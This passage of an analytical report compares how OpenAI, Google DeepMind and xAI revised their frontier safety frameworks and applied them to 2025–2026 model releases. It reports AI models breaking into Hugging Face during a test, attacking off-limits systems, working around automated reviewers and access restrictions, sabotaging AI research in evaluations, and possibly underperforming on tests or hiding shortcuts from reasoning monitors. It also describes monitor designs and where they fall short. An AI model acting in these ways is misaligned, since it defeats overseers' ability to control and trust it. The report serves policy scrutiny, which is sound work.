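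OpenAI could not have made the demonstration in February 2026. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. It also monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and wrote that this would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The Midas Project's reading is better, and OpenAI appears not to have met a requirement of its own framework.

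Even if its reading were correct, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated uncertainty in two opposite ways. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of it. However, OpenAI itself described the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than any other model it had tested. Apollo used short tests and told the model to commit sabotage, so the results show ability rather than intent. Apollo still warned that the gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, such as OpenAI's.

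OpenAI disclosed its interpretation on the day of the release, which allowed outsiders to challenge it. It could easily have gone further by publishing a corrected framework, with the reason for the change, before the release. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's later account, Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model ships.

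The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Fortune reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards against misalignment. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached Critical for the first time. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, without the clarification OpenAI had promised in February.

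## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In 2025 the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* remarked that this threshold "sounds extremely high", and less than a year and a half later OpenAI had a model that met it.

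### From warning to release in 27 days

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI had handled uncertainty the same way in February, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive evidence.

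OpenAI gave a longer account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It still had its largest planned run on hold, and many other Astra jobs were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems.

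OpenAI had also built a new monitoring system. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind the Hugging Face breach because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

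The Critical rating did not cause all of this delay. OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause was a response to the break-in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company had begun tightening its controls before it reached its conclusion about Astra. The rating led to further restrictions, but OpenAI has not published its original planned release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the rating added.

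On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### How strong the evidence was

The best evidence came from long exercises that OpenAI's experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and asked it to break into each. The experts could step in for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. It adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It developed a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers.

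Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra's best success rate on it was 31.5%. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

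OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating. It has described two hardened targets that Astra broke into from start to finish, which is arguably not "many", and the outside tester's result also supported a lower rating. OpenAI instead chose the stricter reading of its rule, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

The 2025 rewrite of the framework probably made it easier for Astra to meet the Critical threshold, because the beta's condition about unknown flaws covered all software, and Astra had not shown an ability that broad. The other condition, inventing a complete attack, was worded the same way in the beta, so Astra might have been Critical under the old text too. But OpenAI cited Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws to explain the rating, and most of the published evidence concerns that ability.

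OpenAI had also changed its tests since February. It retired CVE-Bench and its prepared hacking puzzles, two of the three tests behind the first High cybersecurity rating, because models had nearly mastered them. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology. It had replaced two of its three biology tests for Critical capability, but it reported Astra's scores on the old ones one last time. Astra scored below the pass mark on both the old and new tests, so the switch did not affect the rating. The system card gives pass marks for the biology tests but none for Critical capability in cybersecurity, so outsiders can't tell what score would have kept Astra below that threshold.

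### The safeguards and their results

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI's main published results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses cyber requests written to get round its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Completes requests for a demonstration attack, with ordinary access | 5% | 2.4% |
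| Completes the same requests, with access for vetted defenders | 90% | 92% |
| Attacks off-limits systems when its assigned hacking task is too hard | 56% | 0% |
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |

The refusal figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the requests to defeat earlier models. However, half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those. About one request in twelve still succeeded. These figures are for the model alone. In ordinary use, an attacker would also have to get past classifiers that can block an answer. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and can suspend or ban those accounts.

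OpenAI also restricted who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Fortune). A small group of testers would get them first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people and organisations that defend computer systems. The table shows how important this restriction is, since vetted defenders could get a demonstration attack from Astra about as reliably as from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra is much better at finding flaws to attack.

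OpenAI used at least 200,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks. It found new ones that made Astra help develop attacks, and added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This result is not directly comparable with the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, for which specialists found six complete universal jailbreaks of one part of the safeguards. Astra's testers attacked all the safeguards together, and judged a jailbreak partly by how far it weakened the model's hacking ability.

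OpenAI relied on training and on a monitor that can pause a task to guard against harmful actions that nobody requested. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before the monitor reacts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

The zeros in the table are encouraging, but they come from narrow tests. The test of off-limits systems, which OpenAI designed after the break-in, used two planted services in unusually difficult hacking exercises. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, stressing that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

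### A standard written while the model waited

Under version 2 of the framework, if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The company also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. An appendix gave examples of suitable safeguards, but only for the High level.

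OpenAI had published neither a Critical standard nor an update when it issued its warning about Astra. It worked out the new security requirements in the weeks after the break-in and was still tightening them for its largest training runs in August. Everything the public knows about its safeguards for a Critical model therefore dates from the weeks when Astra was awaiting release.

Whether OpenAI observed the halt is debatable. It continued the work on Astra that met the new requirements, although the rule contains no exception for such work. In 2025, Mowshowitz had summarised the level as "critical capability, do not train further". In OpenAI's defence, the halt applied to models that had reached the threshold, and the company did not conclude that Astra had done so until about 1 September. By then it could argue that it had specified a standard, since the rule did not require it to publish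 one. A complete halt would also have stopped the training and testing that made the model safer. The beta had explicitly allowed this safety work, but version 2 did not mention it.

On this reading, OpenAI followed the wording of the rule, but the rule loses most of its force because a company can end the halt whenever it decides that it has specified a standard, without first showing the standard to anyone outside. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by publishing even a short appendix on Critical safeguards before it restarted the large run. Version 2 also required an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, meaning a minimum level of performance. OpenAI published many results for Astra but not the thresholds it had set, which may be in an internal report that it has only summarised.

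A standard written in 2025 would probably have missed the gaps in monitoring that OpenAI discovered through the break-in, which is a good reason for not having written one then. But OpenAI could have published a provisional version and corrected it later. It would then have had to explain any difference between the standard it expected to need and the one Astra met.

### Would the beta have allowed the release?

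Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI could release any model that scored medium or below in repeat tests, run with safeguards in place and using the worst known ways around them. The beta rated a model medium if it made skilled attackers more productive, for example by saving them more than half their time on important tasks, and high if it could produce valuable attacks on hardened targets by itself.

Version 2 dropped this repeat test, but some of OpenAI's work on Astra resembles it. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration attack. OpenAI also tested the safeguarded model against previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on known ones. None led to a successful attack in OpenAI's main benchmark. On this evidence, the public version would probably have scored medium, so OpenAI could have released it under the beta.

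The version for vetted defenders is a harder case, because it completed 92% of the same requests and a repeat test might have rated it high or even critical. The beta suggested that limiting a model to trusted parties could be an effective safeguard, so OpenAI could have argued that vetting users lowered the risk to medium. No test of the model could have confirmed this, and the result would have depended on judgment, as it did under version 2.

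The beta had two further requirements for models that were critical before safeguards. First, OpenAI needed "dependable evidence" that such a model would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. The results on harmful actions are relevant evidence, but OpenAI's own warnings about their limits make it doubtful that they are dependable. Second, OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards ready by the time the model reached the critical level during development. In August, OpenAI discovered that Astra might already have reached that level, and then paused work that lacked the necessary protection. If Astra counted as critical under the beta's wording, OpenAI probably missed this deadline, though it could still have released the model in September.

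Version 2 therefore seems to have made little difference to whether the public could use Astra. It mainly affected development, by replacing a deadline for safeguards with a halt that OpenAI could lift by writing a standard.

### Whether the rule worked

There is a substantial case that it did. OpenAI had described this kind of danger in 2023, long before it had a model that posed it. When the company found that Astra came close, it announced the finding within a day and treated its uncertainty as a reason to act. It accepted expensive monitoring, delayed training and kept the most advanced abilities from most customers. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Once it had publicly linked Astra to the Critical threshold, it could hardly release the model without explaining why the safeguards were good enough.

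The break-in makes this case harder to prove because it gave OpenAI separate reasons for many of the same measures. But some measures followed directly from the assessment. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools.

Critics can reply that OpenAI decided for itself what "sufficiently minimize" meant. Its staff chose the tests and the safeguards, and its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a report that the public can't read. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision, but no outside body had to approve the release. When OpenAI introduced version 2, it promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing a risk meant in practice, but it had published only that general phrase for Critical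 models.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the same vagueness sixteen months earlier and concluded that version 2 "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's release supports that objection on safeguards, because the published rule would not have required OpenAI to wait even if the model had refused 80% of the adversarial requests instead of 91.5%.

The objection is weaker against the threshold itself, which was specific enough to make OpenAI slow down. An outsider could compare its description with the evidence and see why the company thought Astra had reached it. But the rule set no standard for the safeguards, so an outsider could not assess them in the same way, and the rule was a poor guide to when OpenAI could resume.

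### Later GPT-6 models and the revised framework

On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High in cybersecurity. They have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, not the stronger set built for Astra. The test results support rating them lower than Astra, so OpenAI was still applying its threshold to what each model could do, as the framework requires. On the benchmark of recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time and GPT-6 Luna not at all. In a test of breaking out of restricted software, each solved one of 22 challenges, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Astra solved ten. The Safety Advisory Group found enough evidence to recommend rating both models below Critical.

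A week later OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on Astra and keep working for long periods with their own computer and browser. It added tests of dots to Astra's system card. Dots committed no severe breaches in a test that gave them a series of tasks with changing permissions. But moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% to 19.7% of trials when OpenAI increased the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten. The extra testing was worthwhile because a rating based on a model's abilities doesn't show how it will behave when it works for longer with less supervision.

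OpenAI has been slower to revise the Preparedness Framework, and does not appear to have issued a new version by early December 2026. On 18 August, it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together and to reflect the abilities of future models. Sixteen days later, it released Astra under the April 2025 text. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to show how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation. Until OpenAI issues a new version, its published rule for the next Critical model is still to halt development until it has specified a standard. The closest thing to such a standard is the account of what it did for Astra.

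## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

OpenAI had no published standard for a Critical model's safeguards when Astra came close to that level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is meant to prevent this situation by setting an alarm below each of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so that the company has time to prepare.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of the framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. Its list ends with version 3.1, and Zhu counts the same four. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under version 2.0, Gemini 3 Pro under 3.0 and Gemini 4 Argon under 3.1, so it judged each generation by a different version.

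### An alarm below the threshold

Google tests for dangerous abilities with what it calls early warning evaluations. The alert threshold is the result that triggers a warning. It has to be low enough that a model scoring just below it can't reach the critical capability level (CCL) before Google tests again. Suppose a test score of 80 corresponds to the CCL, and models gain at most 15 points between tests. The alert threshold must then be 65 or lower. If models start gaining 25 points, Google must lower the threshold to 55 or test more often. Every version of the framework since 2.0 has allowed either change.

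How often Google tests therefore matters as much as where it sets the alarm threshold. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said only that it intended to test "regularly". Version 3.0 tied testing to releases, so Google would assess each new frontier model for its first release outside the company, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

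Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a condition for repeating the full assessment on later versions of a model. Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If a new version is much better at programming, for example, Google may run a lighter set of tests and decide that nothing more is needed. This saves effort on harmless upgrades, but Google has to predict roughly what a full assessment would find before deciding whether to do one. The rule now covers fewer new versions, but Google's list of changes mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

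Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google also compares a new model version with the last one that had a full assessment. This is stricter than comparing it with its immediate predecessor, because a series of small improvements can't add up unnoticed.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards. But if Google finds the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". This can be the right response, because a test that is much easier than the real task will produce false alarms. But the framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds, so readers of the framework alone can't tell when one has changed. Google could solve this by publishing the old and new thresholds and reporting the model's result against both.

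### Same names, different thresholds

Google has rewritten most of its thresholds at least twice. The table paraphrases four of them.

| Threshold | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, acceleration | Could greatly speed up research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, until progress is well above 2020–2024 rates, for example double | Has sped up AI development until progress is well above "historical rates" |
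| AI research, automation | Could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Can do so at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Weapons | Helps a non-expert make a known biological threat, or an expert make a new one | Helps a poorly resourced attacker enough to make a mass-casualty event substantially more achievable | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
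| Major cyberattacks | Lets an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

The first row's threshold changes from tripling algorithmic progress to doubling overall progress. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, these are equivalent, so the smaller number doesn't make the threshold stricter. In a normal year in that example, better methods and more computing power each contribute 3×, for a total gain of 9×. If methods improve at triple the usual pace, they contribute 3 × 3 × 3, or 27×, in a year. With the usual 3× from computing power, the total is 81×, which equals two normal years of progress.

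Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed both the "2x" and the reference period. Suppose AI progress ran at one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, and AI tools raised it to 1.5 units in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. Under version 2.0, the 2026 rate is more than double the reference rate, so the model responsible has reached the threshold. Under version 3.0, Google could count 2025 as part of history and conclude that progress has sped up by only 60%, and the text does not specify whether that is "substantial". Google could also read the new wording strictly and decide that the threshold was reached in 2025. The figure was only an example, and removing it does not necessarily weaken the rule, but it does make the rule much harder for anyone outside Google to apply.

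A smaller edit to the same sentence more clearly relaxes the threshold. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development this much, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the rate of progress, but that Google had not yet used for this, would have reached the old threshold but not the new one. Google normally assesses a model before release, when its staff have had little time to use it, so it can mostly confirm only afterwards whether the model has reached the new threshold. The alert threshold could compensate for this if Google based it on what a model can do.

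Google's announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), mentions neither edit. It says Google "sharpened our CCL definitions" to identify the threats that most need strict treatment. That fairly describes the change to the automation threshold, which now specifies whose work a model must be able to do, but it poorly describes the change to the acceleration threshold, which became vaguer. Version 3.0 itself lists only the dates of earlier versions, so the removal of the word "can" is a silent revision by the definition used here. Anthropic has redefined its own acceleration threshold twice since introducing it in February 2026, but its definitions still contain a number that readers can compare.

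Google made the weapons threshold stricter by extending it to attackers with moderate resources, but loosened both the weapons and cyberattack thresholds by replacing their criteria, a mass-casualty event and a tenfold cost reduction, with "severe" harm, which the framework does not define. Google also dropped two thresholds. Version 2.0 no longer included the first version's threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented computers, and version 3.0 no longer included one for automating attacks on poorly defended organisations.

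For these thresholds, Google measures added harm against a stable baseline, a world without generative AI, so rivals' models don't affect the comparison.

### What Google tightened

Version 3.0 introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework after deciding that it did not meet the criteria for a tracked risk. Google set a threshold despite similar uncertainty, and the threshold commits it to testing for an ability that may matter less than it fears.

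The same version extended the rules to some models that only Google's staff use. Previously, a model that had reached a CCL needed an approved safety case (a structured argument that its risks are acceptable) only before "general availability". Version 3.0 required one before any external release and, for models that had reached an AI research CCL, before large-scale internal use as well. Flynn and colleagues explained that these models might act without direction and that companies would probably build them into their AI development.

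In version 3.1, Google changed "large scale" internal use to "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. A small team using a model to write security software would now need approval, which was less clear before. A company-wide assistant that summarised emails might no longer need it. The change is probably an improvement because the new wording tracks danger more closely than the number of users does, but Google left it out of its list of changes.

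Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is "significant but not severe". An alert threshold only warns that a model may soon reach a CCL, but a model that reaches a TCL is already dangerous enough to need an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. It needs a full safety case only if it reaches a CCL. Google has set one TCL for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second if it can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

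In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomes the earlier trigger but finds both definitions too loose. The staff member writes that the weapons TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins. The staff member also asks which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth threshold, which they consider arguably the most important TCL to get right.

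Versions 2.0 and 3.0 already had a CCL with almost the same wording as the stealth threshold, but in version 3.0 Google called it illustrative and attached no rules for accepting the risk. A model that reaches the threshold now gets periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk internal use, so the rule is tighter in that respect. But the earlier versions also had a second level, for a model able to undermine human control even while Google monitored its written reasoning, and version 3.1 has no equivalent. In its list of changes, Google says it merged misalignment with AI research but doesn't mention removing this level.

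Google also raised its recommended security level for the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation CCLs from SL2, the second of RAND's five levels, to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Examples include background checks, staff dedicated to insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. Google kept its higher recommendations of SL3 and SL4 for the AI research thresholds.

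### Who accepts the risk

Version 3.0 was the first to summarise when Google would consider a model's risks acceptable. A model passed automatically if it had reached no CCL; otherwise, it needed adequate safeguards for its release and adequate security for its weights. When judging the safeguards, Google could take into account other models already on the market, because a release adds little risk "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations".

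Google's thresholds ignore rivals' models, but its release decision can take them into account. For example, a Google model reaches the weapons critical capability level (CCL) if it would substantially help an attacker compared with a world without AI. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google can still conclude that its own release adds little danger and accept lighter protection. OpenAI's framework also requires its reviewers to consider other companies' models. It has a separate competitor clause as well, and OpenAI must announce when it uses that clause, whereas Google has no such duty.

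The security requirement is also flexible. Google recommends Security Level 2+ to the whole industry but does not bind itself to it. A model can pass with a lower level if Google judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches the protection other companies give to similar models. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

Google made these criteria firmer in version 3.1 by removing the words "for example". Under version 3.0, it would consider the risk acceptable "if, for example" a model met the listed conditions, which left room for other routes to approval. The conditions are now requirements. Google's change list doesn't mention this edit either, which suggests that not all of its omissions are attempts to hide weaker rules.

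Successive versions of the framework weakened and then dropped the passage on pausing. Under version 1.0, if a model triggered an alert before its safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as building more precise tests. Under version 2.0, Google's response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such passage. Releases must still wait for approval, so the change mainly affects development, which can now continue without deployment safeguards as long as Google considers the weights secure enough.

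It has also become harder to tell who gives approval. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as bodies that might approve a response plan. Later versions refer only to "the appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that this version doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may well have clear internal rules on this, and it could name the committee with very little effort.

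### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free, without publishing any information about safety tests. PauseAI, a campaign group that accuses Google of violating its Seoul commitments, describes the model as arguably the most capable any company had released by then. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Google published the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the public got access.

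The delay did not violate the text of version 2.0, which required approval of a safety case only before a model that had reached a CCL became generally available, and set no deadline for publishing results. The delay also does not show that Google had skipped its tests. But when anyone can use an experimental model, an attacker can get the same help from it as from a finished one. The number and trustworthiness of the users should therefore matter more than what the company calls the release.

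Google largely closed this gap in version 3.0 by requiring an assessment for the first external deployment, whatever its label. Version 3.1 makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate governance function accepts the remaining risk. A free public launch like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would not qualify. But neither version sets a deadline for publishing the findings, so Google could delay publication again without violating the framework.

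Google's plans for reporting on dangerous capabilities also changed that spring. In the April card, it promised separate reports "at regular cadences", including one "coming soon". The introduction to the 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) no longer included this promise. Google did publish a separate framework report with Gemini 3 Pro in November, and a much longer safety and security report with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

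Google DeepMind also wrote a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness at the level of the best humans, so showing that it lacks one of them is enough. This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the model's intentions or on any safeguard, but it stops working once a model has both abilities. Its threshold for concern is also higher than the framework's warning level, which requires only enough stealth to get past basic oversight.

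### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

In its framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google looked for ways the model could plausibly help attackers enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. This follows the wording of version 3.0 of the framework, published two months earlier. Version 3.0 kept the name "Cyber uplift level 1" but changed its definition, which affects comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose a model cuts the cost of major attacks by a factor of twelve, but AI also helps defenders enough to keep total damage about the same. That model would reach the threshold in version 2.0 but probably not in version 3.0. Google could therefore give two models with identical test results different ratings on a threshold with the same name.

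Google then released several more models based on Gemini 3. It published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February and a card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) in August, describing the latter as a further version with improved core reasoning. Under version 3.1 of the framework, two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Whether such an upgrade gets a full assessment thus depends on Google's view of how much it has improved and whether the improvement matters for safety. Better reasoning could help with almost every dangerous task, so this kind of upgrade is a good test of how strictly Google applies the rule.

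Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* on 1 October that Google had first released the model, without guardrails, to a select group of cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program. According to Google, the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic and OpenAI had also given vetted defenders more freedom than ordinary users, so by late 2026 all three companies relied on access limits as well as training and filters. Google's exception for low-risk releases could have covered the first release, although releasing a model without guardrails is low-risk only if Google chooses its users well.

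Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and separately against the two new TCLs. It also covers outside testing and how well the safeguards withstand attempts to break them. The weapons assessment considers whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

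Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. These findings suggest that Argon was below both research CCLs, since one requires a substantial acceleration and the other requires a model to replace a whole team. The first finding could mean a speedup of 5% or 50%, and version 3.0 removed the "2x" figure that would have shown how close either was to the threshold. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview was also hard to check, but it at least referred to a stated figure.

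In the same report, Google assessed whether Argon cheats, oversteps its instructions, or satisfies their wording but not their purpose. These findings can affect approval. Under version 3.1, Google may accept a model that has reached the stealth TCL without showing that its safeguards are sufficient, if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The tests support that judgement only to the extent that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect it is being tested.

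Version 3.1 requires extra safeguards if the remaining risk from internal use is too high, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Monitoring helps only if that reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. If a model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, anyone who relied on its reasoning could think it had improved. Version 3.0 had a level for models that Google could no longer safely oversee by reading their reasoning, but Google had removed that level by the time it assessed Argon.

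## xAI's numerical criteria and Meta's rewritten framework

Google removed two figures from its thresholds in September 2025. A month earlier, xAI, which develops the Grok models, wrote two figures into its release criteria and kept them for ten months. Meta built its framework around descriptions of the disasters it wants to prevent. Comparing xAI and Meta helps show which kind of criterion is easier to keep constant.

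xAI has published five versions of its framework. Zhu found no changelog, redline or announcement for any of the four revisions, so readers have to compare the texts themselves.

### The example marks of February 2025

The first version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* of 10 February 2025, has a table of tests with "X%" in place of pass marks and an example beside each. xAI intended to choose the real marks later.

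| Test | What it measures | Example mark | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory knowledge | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best models 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty laboratory protocols | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
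| Cybench | Professional hacking challenges | 30% | Leading model 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 50% | None given |

A model had to score below each mark, and every example mark in the first six rows is lower than what GPT-4, another leading model or human experts had scored. Grok could stay below the marks by knowing little or by refusing to answer. As Grok learned more, it would have had to refuse more often, so the marks would have become harder to stay below. They would also have made Grok less useful to biologists, since fixing a laboratory protocol is ordinary scientific work.

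xAI wrote that safeguards were "adequate only if" Grok's scores stayed within the marks. It then added that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks on a particular test, for instance if a model good at hacking helped defenders more than attackers. Ten days later, in a second edition of xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), it also allowed Grok to answer restricted requests from anyone if the information was already easy to find.

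xAI's drafts probably never governed a release. They covered only models "not currently in development". That excluded Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 but, by its own later account, began training in about September 2024. The first model on xAI's list that the drafts would have covered is Grok 4.1, which it began training in about May 2025. But xAI replaced the drafts in August, before it released Grok 4.1. The replacement took six months, although xAI had promised it within three.

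### Two marks in force

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, published on 20 August 2025, set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

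| Version | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (two drafts) | Example marks on four tests | Example marks on two tests | Example mark: lies less than 50% of the time |
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | None | Dishonest less than half the time |
| December 2025 | Same | None | Same |
| June 2026 | None | None | None |

Suppose the set has 200 restricted questions. A new Grok that answers 12 of them (6%) fails, and one that answers 8 (4%) passes. The advantage of a number is that nobody can argue about what "substantial" or "severe" means, and none of the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind is as easy to apply once the result is known.

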